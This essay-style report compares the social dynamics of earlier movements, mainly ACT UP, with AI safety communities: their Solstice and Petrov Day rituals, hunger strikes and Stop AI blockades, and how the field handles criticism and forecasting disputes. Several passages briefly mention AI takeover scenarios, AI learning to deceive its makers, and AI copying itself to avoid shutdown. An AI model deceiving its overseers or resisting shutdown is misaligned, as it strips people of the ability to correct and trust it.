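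Once they were inside, some of them began to see why trials need comparison groups. AIDS care was improving quickly, so comparing patients on a new drug with patients from earlier years could be badly misleading. Suppose that 50% of patients survived a year in 1986, and that better care alone would have raised this to 65% by 1990. A useless drug introduced in 1990 would appear to save 15 patients in every 100. Researchers avoid this mistake by comparing people who get the drug with similar people who are followed over the same period but don't get it.

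Jim Eigo of ACT UP originally saw no need for placebos, but in 1991 he told a panel that they were useful in some cases, when a short trial could quickly answer an important question. Martin Delaney, who led a separate group called Project Inform, learned a similar lesson from running his own study. He tested a drug from a Chinese cucumber on 42 people, without placebos, and let them take other medicines. Two participants fell into comas, and a leading AIDS researcher accused him of lacking the discipline to ask questions rigorously. Delaney kept defending his "real-world laboratory", but he admitted in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had thought.

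The scientists also changed their practice. Statisticians agreed with the activists that many of the entry rules were pointless. If researchers assign treatments at random, patients can usually take other medicines without spoiling the comparison, and a trial that excludes unusual patients provides little evidence about how to treat them. Researchers also had a practical reason to listen, because activists could help them find volunteers or discourage people from taking part. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, credits the activists with changing how researchers conducted trials, but also notes the tensions this created.

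In *The Crisis in AIDS Research* (Harrington, 1993), Harrington wrote that his own side's hard-won victories, such as the parallel track and faster approval, had created new problems, and he called for changes in how researchers designed and analysed trials. This was a demanding kind of error correction, because he had helped to win those victories and friends of his had needed the drugs.

### Objections and the split

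Some ACT UP members disliked this direction. Members who sat on committees depended on good relations with officials, while others wanted to keep up the pressure from outside. Women in the movement were still fighting over the official definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses common in women with HIV. Without an AIDS diagnosis, women with these illnesses couldn't get disability benefits. All but one of ACT UP's HIV-positive women had died by 2001, according to a Schneps Media article about a history of the movement by Sarah Schulman, a former member. Women in that position may have thought it strange to prioritize better statistics for the next trial.

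Other people doubted that the activists who specialized in treatment had the right to speak for patients. The AIDS researcher Donald Abrams, who was gay, asked why activists thought they represented the gay community any more than he did. Michelle Roland, a treatment activist, later said that she had represented activists, not people with AIDS.

In 1992 Harrington and fewer than two dozen others left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group. Schulman believes the split signaled the start of ACT UP's decline. ACT UP was already losing members to illness, death and exhaustion, so it's hard to tell how much harm the departure did.

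Epstein warns against treating the activists' education as a simple triumph, because learning the experts' language also changed the activists. I would only partly agree with a critic who said that officials had captured the specialists, because the specialists changed the trials as well as their own opinions, and Harrington was still attacking the trials network after four years inside it. They changed their minds about how to find effective drugs, but still held the belief that had brought them together, that people were dying because the authorities had done too little.

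### How the groups differed

| | Martin's group | Democratic Workers Party | ACT UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could speak** | Followers could voice doubts, but messages from Martin and "Brother Henry" carried the most weight | Members could criticise each other, but not the leader | Members argued openly |
| **Contact with outsiders** | Frequent, with visitors and other UFO believers | Little, and under strict rules | Constant, with doctors, statisticians and officials |
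| **Cost of leaving** | Low for most, high for the Laugheads | Very high: home, income, friends and fear of reprisals | Loss of friends and support, but no formal penalty |
| **Leadership** | One prophet | One leader with power to expel | Many leaders, none in full control |
| **Feedback from the world** | A date that passed | Almost none, since the revolution had no deadline | Trial results and deaths, over several years |

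Members of all three groups had made sacrifices, so sacrifice alone can't explain why they handled challenges so differently. Dixon's party and ACT UP are the most useful comparison, because both demanded a great deal of their members for years. ACT UP's members could argue without risking their homes and could check their opinions with independent statisticians. The source of the ordeal may matter too. ACT UP's worst experiences came from a virus and the police, whereas the party itself inflicted its members' worst experiences and used them to frighten people into agreement.

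Clear feedback is probably a large part of why Martin's followers dispersed so quickly. Most of them also had little to lose. The Laugheads had lost the most, and they were still associating with Martin and waiting for saucers months later. This fits the idea that sacrifice makes a belief harder to abandon, but the Laugheads were keen on UFOs before they met her, so they may have been the most enthusiastic to begin with.

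The three groups differ in five ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Nobody measured identity fusion in any of the groups. Survivors of the party and of ACT UP told most of their stories years later, when they knew how things had ended.

### What a split does to disagreement

When the Treatment Action Group left ACT UP, fewer people remained to defend controlled trials at ACT UP's meetings. Those who left kept defending them from a separate organization. A split can therefore reduce disagreement within each group while preserving it in the movement as a whole.

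Suppose 80 members of a group hold one view and 20 hold another. Two members chosen at random will disagree about 32% of the time. If 18 of the minority leave to start their own group, two random members of the old group will disagree only about 5% of the time, and members of the new group won't disagree at all, although the movement as a whole is still divided 80 to 20. Leaving together is better for error correction than leaving one by one, because an organised minority can raise money, do research and publish its objections without first winning a vote in the old group. But its former colleagues no longer have to listen to its arguments.

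*Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) reviews decades of research on such quarrels. It distinguishes infighting, in which members argue but stay, from schism, in which some members leave. Older work treated both as harmful. A 1975 study of 53 American protest groups found that those that split were more likely to fail, but it measured only formal schisms, and failing groups may also be more likely to split. Later studies found that infighting can help activists invent new tactics and notice problems that consensus would have hidden.

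Some of these researchers predict that exclusive groups, which demand long trial periods and strict obedience, will produce more breakaway factions than inclusive ones. These cases don't fit the prediction neatly. ACT UP split even though it was open to almost anyone, while Dixon's party, which was extremely exclusive, expelled its critics one after another until it collapsed. Perhaps a faction needs some freedom to organise before it can leave as a group.

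Groups that split over a belief can later come to agree on it. In the late 1960s some conservative members from Ohio left the National Organization for Women because it had decided to support abortion rights. They founded the Women's Equity Action League, which adopted abortion rights a few years later. By then the larger organisation had become prominent enough to define what feminism stood for, so the league may have changed its position to keep up with the movement rather than because anyone had persuaded it. Ghaziani and Kretschmer note that researchers have seldom separated conflict within organisations from conflict between them, which makes it hard to know how often groups that have split still learn from each other.

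## What rituals and sacrifices do AI safety communities share?

Members of AI safety groups mostly share a yearly evening of songs and speeches, and some also share homes, offices and friends. A few have gone on hunger strike or been to jail. The groups don't seem to haze recruits or make members hand over their income.

### Secular Solstice

The largest ceremony is Secular Solstice, the winter holiday of the rationalist community. Rationalists, many of whom read LessWrong, are people who try to improve how they reason. Their community partly overlaps with the AI safety community. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that the December 2025 guest list included many AI researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two AI safety non-profits.

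Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism for humanism, started the Solstice holiday in December 2011. He and 19 friends met in a New York apartment and lit it with oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers. About 50 people came in 2012. Nearly 500 came to the Berkeley event on 6 December 2025, which had a live band and a 28-person choir. Rationalists hold other Solstices across North America and in Britain, New Zealand and Russia, and some people host small private ones.

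The evening moves from light to darkness and back to light. The audience sings together, and between songs people give speeches about humanity's past, present and future. The 2025 event began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", and the chandeliers dimmed a little with each sadder song or speech. In some years the darkest point is a reading of Yudkowsky's essay "Beyond the Reach of God", about how nothing in the universe guarantees humanity's survival. The lights then come up for more defiant songs. The last song in 2025 was about people leaving Earth and perhaps outliving it.

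AI used to have a smaller part in Solstice. In his list of the assumptions behind the event, Arnold says only that AI is quite possible and will probably shape the future dramatically, for better or worse. He prefers to keep specific claims out of the lyrics so that the community can drop a false claim even if the song is pretty. By 2025, though, he thought doom was more likely than not. In *Future Proofing Solstice*, he wrote that he had worried since 2022 that the event couldn't help people face extinction in a healthy way. He felt he should either confront the question once or admit openly that Solstice would avoid it.

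So he hosted the event himself. At its turning point, his voice broke as he told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Later speakers talked about how to live with that possibility. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher, adapted a C.S. Lewis essay about nuclear war and urged people to go on working, singing and playing with their children.

Arnold wrote in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that he hadn't wanted to persuade anyone else that AI would probably kill everyone soon. He guessed that fewer than a quarter of the audience, at most about 125 people, were as pessimistic as he was. A holiday's founder who says this on a dark stage seems likely to persuade somebody, but he did take precautions. He invited people he expected to dislike the theme to three rehearsals, and was still rewriting a speech with one of them shortly before the doors opened. He also told the audience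 they could step out, and afterwards offered a refund to anyone who had left feeling worse.

Some people left halfway through. Arnold reported that, in the feedback, a small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the evening moving. He has said that making AI pessimism the theme every year would be unhealthy.

Arnold had wanted the evening's programme to include one speaker who wasn't working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but he didn't find one. A few people considered speaking but decided against it because the mood didn't feel right to them. The audience therefore heard a narrower range of outlooks than he had planned.

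### The argument over ritual

Arnold defines a ritual as a symbolic action that transforms the person who performs it, and he accepts that this makes it risky. He argues that ritual threatens clear thinking less than ordinary exposure to peers' beliefs, which almost everyone accepts by default. He also thinks ritual helps people take in truths that are hard to feel, such as the scale of a disaster or that they are not alone. Since 2012 he has published a notice asking people to consider beforehand, with a clear head, whether the ideas in the ceremony seem true and good.

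The comparison with peers is plausible in one respect, since people know when a Solstice starts and ends but may never notice how much they have picked up from their housemates. However, Solstice-goers sing with the same people they talk to for the rest of the year, so the proper comparison is between having those friends with and without Solstice. Arnold measures neither. The experiment in which chanting the same words made people less likely to share what they knew gives some reason for concern, although a theatre audience isn't making a decision together.

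Some of the objections are about singing. One LessWrong commenter said a sing-along would make them very uncomfortable and asked whether people would feel pressure to join in. The commenter also found it unsettling that organisers used Yudkowsky's writings rather like a sermon. At the 2012 Solstice, a singer performed a song that only he and Arnold knew, and within seconds about 50 people were singing along. This delighted Arnold, because he hopes such events will give people back the confidence to sing. A sceptic could see it as a sign that crowds follow readily.

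Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who lived in a rationalist group house and worked at an AI safety office, hadn't planned to attend Secular Solstice, but went after about five people told him they particularly wanted his opinion. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, he disagreed with the event's overall story. He also observed that people who hear a controversial doctrine in a talk may argue with the speaker afterwards, but are more likely to smile and sing along if they hear it in a song. A regular organiser replied to his post that he was right to feel he didn't belong, because the event presupposes a worldview instead of arguing for it.

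Another attendee worried about a false appearance of consensus and proposed several remedies. Organisers could explain in advance which emotions they meant to produce and how. They could give the audience five minutes to consider whether to go ahead, and let objectors stand and be counted instead of slipping out. They could also plant a few dissenters. The idea comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist who found in the 1950s that people went along with an obviously wrong majority much less often when one other person disagreed with it.

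Arnold agreed with the aim but thought most of this would be hard to do with hundreds of people. He argued that songs and stories become sacred partly by staying the same from year to year, and that a script everyone agreed with would be too bland to inspire anybody. He was more open to silent but visible signs of disagreement, and to a place where people could argue afterwards. Providing that place would take little effort, but the ceremony itself would still look unanimous.

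### Petrov Day

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as a malfunction. Some rationalists mark the date with small gatherings, candles and readings about the history of civilisation and its near-disasters.

LessWrong held its own version in 2019, when its moderators gave 125 users codes that could take down the site's front page for the day. Nobody used them. The next year the moderators gave codes to 270 users, and one entered his after someone posing as an administrator tricked him. The front page went down, and users disagreed about whether the exercise was a game or a serious test of trust.

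Petrov Day doesn't fit well with the idea that ritual breeds conformity, because it honours a man who doubted an alarm from his own side's equipment. The button exercise fits that idea better, since participants were supposed to leave the button alone and anyone who pressed it could expect criticism from people they knew.

### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and that the company did not respond. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge to protest against a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. He was therefore willing to suffer for a cause before he worked on AI, so his fast is poor evidence of how the AI safety community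 affects its members.

But his example spread. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and wrote in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* that he was there to support Reichstadter. He wanted the company's chief executive to say publicly that it would halt work on its most advanced models if every other major company agreed to do the same. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after fainting and consulting two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Denys Sheremet, who had started with him, planned to continue.

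Elliot Callender, aged 22, began the next hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) notes that his daily posts started that day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that 2 December was day ten of his fast, which matches that start date. His main demand is that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable and each version gets better at improving the next.

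TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any of which would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt its AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, or if somebody produced a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions. He therefore has several ways to stop without a victory. Deciding that AI isn't so dangerous is not on the list, though presumably that would also end the strike.

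A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several other people sat down with Callender at a table laid with empty plates. This made one man's protest closer to a shared ceremony, though most of those at the table probably fasted for a day at most.

Other people who worry about AI have been lukewarm about such tactics. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that Reichstadter's fast couldn't force Anthropic to do anything and would get attention mainly from people who already agreed. The commenter suspected that its hidden purpose was to "demonstrate fealty" to other radicals. That would make the fast a costly signal to insiders, but it wouldn't explain why Reichstadter also fasted for other causes, in front of quite different audiences.

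### Blockades and jail

Reichstadter had helped found Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on AI that is at least as capable as people. He met his co-founder through Pause AI, a protest group whose code of conduct requires members to obey the law, and they set up Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience. People willing to risk arrest have thus sorted themselves into a separate organisation.

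According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. A jury later convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, an activist of retirement age and former professor at a local college.

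Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and fines that she could pay off with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and that about 20 protesters came to hear the group announce the sentence. She said the verdict hadn't deterred her.

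A larger crowd gathered in the rain outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, counted more than 100 demonstrators and at least four people handcuffed for blocking the doors, including Reichstadter. AFP's *We don't want to die* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred.

Stop AI also held a gentler ceremony, the "Vigil for Humanity," outside San Francisco City Hall in late 2025. Members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees.

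Stop AI lost both its founders in 2025, although they had shared the risks of protest with the other members. Reichstadter left in August after internal disputes. In November his co-founder, apparently frustrated that the group was softening its message about extinction, hit its new leader in an argument over money, and Stop AI expelled him. Shared ordeals evidently don't guarantee agreement, even about how to describe the danger.

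### A movement of mostly mild sacrifices

At least five people fasted over AI in 2025 and 2026, while nearly 500 spent one evening at a Solstice. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures.

This gap doesn't show that they are insincere. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think a hunger strike won't help, as the forum commenter did. Morgan points out that AI safety people have traditionally worked inside companies, research centres and think tanks, and have worried about being taken seriously. Someone with a chance to influence a company's safety policy could waste it by getting arrested outside the company's offices.

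The more common sacrifices are harder to see. People move to the San Francisco Bay Area to be near the companies and research groups, and some then live and work with other members. Heninger lived and worked within the community. Arnold, who has called himself a "village priest", helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is now a conference and research centre. Lighthaven housed out-of-town visitors for the 2025 Solstice.

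It's unclear how many people live this way. Moving for work is normal in most professions, and many people who do it probably don't see it as a sacrifice. But a move can leave someone with few friends or job prospects outside the community, which makes leaving harder. Housemates also have far more chances to influence one another than people who meet once a year.

The table sorts these practices by the features that seem to matter in the research on bonding and conformity.

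| Practice | Pleasant or painful | Voluntary or required | How often | Contested belief it affirms | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular Solstice | Mostly pleasant, with a deliberately sad middle | Voluntary | Yearly | Usually a broad secular outlook; in 2025, also that AI may soon kill everyone | Nearly 500 in Berkeley in 2025 |
| Petrov Day | Solemn or playful | Voluntary | Yearly | Little that members dispute | 270 held codes in 2020 |
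| Hunger strikes | Painful | Voluntary | Rare, lasting days or weeks | That AI companies must stop | At least five in 2025 and 2026 |
| Blockades | Stressful, with a risk of jail | Voluntary | Occasional | That AI companies must stop | At least four arrests on 19 November 2026 |
| Shared homes and work | Mostly pleasant | Voluntary, though a job may require a move | Continuous | None directly | Unknown |

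None of these practices is a test that newcomers must pass, so the experiments on severe initiations apply only loosely. The hunger strikes are the most painful, but Whitehouse and Lanman's theory is about people who suffer together, and the strikers mostly suffered alone or in pairs. The research on singing, marching and pleasant festivals better fits what most members do. In an online discussion of Solstice, one participant suggested that sitting through uncomfortable stories together is a small ordeal. Another replied that most of the closeness at birthday parties comes from talking and laughing.

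No published study seems to have measured identity fusion in any of these communities, so nobody knows whether their members are unusually fused or whether Solstice makes them more so. Arnold already sends attendees a feedback form, so he could easily find out by asking them to fill in the seven-item fusion scale a month before the event, the day after and again in the spring.

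## How do AI safety communities treat criticism of their central claims?

Members of AI safety communities criticise one another constantly, often in public and under their own names. Organisations in and around the field have paid critics more than $400,000 in prizes. How much this reveals about the communities' openness to dissent depends on what is being criticised. Some critics object to tactics, such as a protest or a line of research. Others object to institutions and people, such as a funder they think has too much influence. The most fundamental criticism is that AI is unlikely to escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

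### Criticism of tactics

Members seem to find tactics easiest to criticise. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts in AI safety, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about the field's prospects and mistakes. Nine said the community relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments. Eight called it too insular, some because it dismissed people who study AI's present harms and some because it shared research on its own forums instead of in academic journals. Five thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which concerns about AI safety helped bring about, was probably bad. Four said members didn't think enough for themselves.

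Many of these people let the interviewer quote them by name, so they were evidently not afraid to make at least some criticisms publicly. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Daniel Filan compared its role in founding the leading AI companies to climate campaigners founding the three biggest oil companies.

However, the interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinions, and everyone he approached already took AI seriously as a threat to humanity's survival. They disagreed about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, two explicitly rejected it, and some worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions.

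Members of the field have also changed their minds about tactics. For years, most thought government policy was a dead end, but many now work on it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended the highly theoretical work of earlier years, arguing that there were no capable AI models to experiment on then, but said the best work is now all empirical. This fits the normative conflict model, in which committed members challenge whatever they think is harming the group's purpose.

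Yudkowsky's reversal was more fundamental. He originally wanted to build highly intelligent AI and only later decided that it would be dangerous by default. Reversals in the other direction are harder to find, which may be because few people change their minds that way, or because someone who stops believing in the danger can take another job without writing about it.

Those who leave may also damage trust in people who share their views. After three people from one research organisation became involved in a start-up that critics expected to speed up AI, casebash complained about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *casebash's Shortform*. He thought forecasting groups should value hiring people with different views because this counters bias, but he said it works only if recruits who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to cash in on the boom. Although he was objecting to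 the three people's conduct, a manager who took the complaint to heart might decide that it was safest to hire only people who were worried about AI.

### The 2022 criticism contest

Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. In 2022 the movement held a contest for criticism of its ideas and work, and the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries.

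Alex Bates won the largest sum, $25,000, for two pieces on how GiveWell, which recommends charities, calculates their cost-effectiveness. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to the ethics of creating future people. Jennifer Lin won the same amount for a review of Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when AI would transform the world.

Lin's review came closest to challenging the core claim of AI safety. Cotra had estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparing it with brains and with evolution. Lin argued that existing kinds of AI might not reach the required abilities just by getting larger, and that nobody knew how to define a range of designs that contained a suitable one and could be searched efficiently. The judges praised her for challenging the forecast's central assumptions. But her review was about when such AI might arrive, so a reader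 could accept it and still expect the AI to be dangerous.

One forum commenter counted only four winning contest entries that criticised effective altruism as a whole. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many such entries the judges received. About 9% of all entries won, so four winners would be proportionate if there were roughly 44 such entries. If there were 100, only 4% of them won, and the judges were harder on them than on other entries.

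Some winners of the criticism contest doubted that effective altruism could really accept criticism. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000, described "EA judo", in which members respond to an objection, even one to the whole project, by saying that it will only make effective altruism better. Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which listed 21 assumptions he thought the contest made. Many of the judges disagreed with him. *What I learned from the criticism contest* says that the best criticism never reached the judges because its author thought it would be unseemly to win.

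The clearest practical effects concerned charities. In response to one entry, GiveWell agreed that it should allow for the benefits of deworming children to fade over time. Had it done so earlier, it would have directed $2 million to $8 million differently. In a separate contest that GiveWell ran itself, it expected one entry to change its estimate for a water-treatment programme by very roughly 5% to 10%, but didn't expect to add or remove any recommended charity. These useful corrections were possible because GiveWell publishes calculations that outsiders can check line by line, whereas few arguments about AI catastrophe are so easy to check.

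One losing entry now looks more important than most of the winners. It warned that the movement depended on very rich donors, particularly Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had failed to acknowledge the resulting conflicts of interest. A judge mentioned it afterwards as worth reading. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, soon after the contest ended, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. The essay didn't predict the fraud, and among 341 entries at least one was likely to look prophetic. Even so, the movement could have investigated these conflicts of interest at the time, whatever its members believed about AI.

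### Cremer and Kemp

The best-known complaint about how the field treats critics came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who released a paper on the study of existential risk in 2021. According to Critiques of EA's *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field, didn't represent the public's values, and might even make a catastrophe more likely.

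Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described the reception of their paper "Democratising Risk" in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. They said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. By their account, some reviewers accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from its donors. Others thanked them in private but didn't want their names connected with the paper.

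Cremer and Kemp also said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This is consistent with attachment making people worse at hearing criticism, but it is weak evidence. Cremer and Kemp judged both hostility and identification themselves, from a small number of reviewers, about half of whom they had sought out because they expected them to be sceptical. If they looked for sceptics among the movement's keenest members, their choice of reviewers would explain the link between hostility and identification.

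They also wrote that many effective altruists had judged the arguments on their merits, disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. They said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about what they had gone through and offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism.

The warnings about the paper mainly concerned money. A scholar who thinks a paper will cost her institute its grants has a reason to discourage it even if she feels no attachment to the movement. The paper also mostly criticised the field's methods, values and concentration of power, so its reception can't show how members would treat someone who thought AI was safe.

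### Prizes for sceptics

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on how soon transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded $225,000 to six of them. One winner argued from financial market data that investors didn't expect such AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default learn to deceive its makers about its goals. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

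Open Philanthropy, a funder whose grants depended on the claim that AI is dangerous, paid people to argue against that claim and then publicised their work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field simply shuts out doubt. But in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one of its staff said that the winning essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

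There are innocent explanations for that. The judges may have known the arguments already, and they sometimes rewarded essays for clearly stating conclusions they rejected. They had also asked for challenges, so it was unsurprising that they received good ones. But people determined not to change their minds can also award prizes. Telling the difference would require the judges' estimates from before and after they read the essays, along with their reasons.

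### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and collected their estimates and reasons. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

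For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

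| Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group, start | Worried group, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little influence on the change. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had come to expect an AI takeover that would not meet the project's definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

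The worried group's median and the sceptics' median changed by similar proportions when expressed as odds. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The sceptics look far more stubborn in percentage points, because their median rose by only 0.02 points while the worried group's fell by five. Superforecasters aren't known for sharing ordeals or group houses, so if they were about as hard to persuade as the worried group, failing to change one's mind is poor evidence of bonding.

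Similar projects in other sciences don't convert many people either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The AI project weakened one popular explanation for the disagreement. After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that the superforecasters might not have had enough time to absorb the arguments. This time they had 80 hours, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Members of the AI safety community who assume that every sceptic has misunderstood the arguments are probably wrong.

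The participants and researchers also came up with about 250 questions, looking for ones that events would settle by 2030 and that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, its answer was expected to narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

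Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity or good sense, since people whose judgement you trust may have changed their minds because they learned something you haven't. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but say they still need to separate the two.

In the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one commenter thought the worried group should be troubled that they had failed to persuade people selected for their good judgement. The commenter also thought the group had more to lose by changing their minds, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate to 2% without much embarrassment. Another commenter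 pointed out that predicting a break with the past requires a longer argument than saying such things have never happened. Both points seem fair, though the first shows only that worried people have a motive for bias, not that they are wrong.

### The pace of progress

Members of the AI safety community have long warned that AI could advance faster than most people expected, and this part of their case can now be tested. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

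Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he might be expected to welcome this result. But he also reported that he had wrongly predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, when models had already reached 94% by September.

The earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. A community that had deferred to these outside sceptics would have become less accurate about the speed of progress.

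Fast progress doesn't prove that AI will be catastrophic. In the 2023 project, the sceptics and the worried group both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Speed is still relevant to that gap, since the median sceptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. People who were calm mainly because AI seemed to be moving slowly now have much less reason to be.

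### How insular is the field?

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the community spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job at an AI company and read the community's research. At every stage she would meet people who already shared the community's main concerns.

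Prize contests look less open given that the community chooses the question, the judges and the winners, and that a critic who wins may end up joining. The criticism can still be sincere, but the number of contests is a poor measure of openness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A study of how a community works can identify such risks, but measuring how often members reject a sound objection would take a different kind of study.

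Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers, funders and company employees in the San Francisco Bay Area and London are often close friends, housemates or partners. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even people who work professionally on AI alignment must first earn the trust of existing members.

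The article also reports a more specific criticism of the evidence for the core claim. Researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from fifty years ago. They warned that a small, tight-knit group of authors who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They still wanted experts to take the risk seriously, so their criticism could be uncomfortable for the field without threatening its reason to exist.

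Insularity has advantages too. Researchers who know one another can share results within days, while even a fast conference takes about three months. Universities also ignored the subject for years, so the people who cared about it had few others to talk to. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's best-known funder, provides most of Transformer's funding even though Transformer publishes journalism that criticises its influence, which suggests that it does not punish all criticism.

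### Two tests of conduct

How a group handles misconduct and disputes among its own members is indirect evidence of how it treats criticism. When Stop AI expelled its co-founder in November 2025, it publicly alleged that he had committed assault and said it had warned the police because it feared he might be a danger to people who develop AI.

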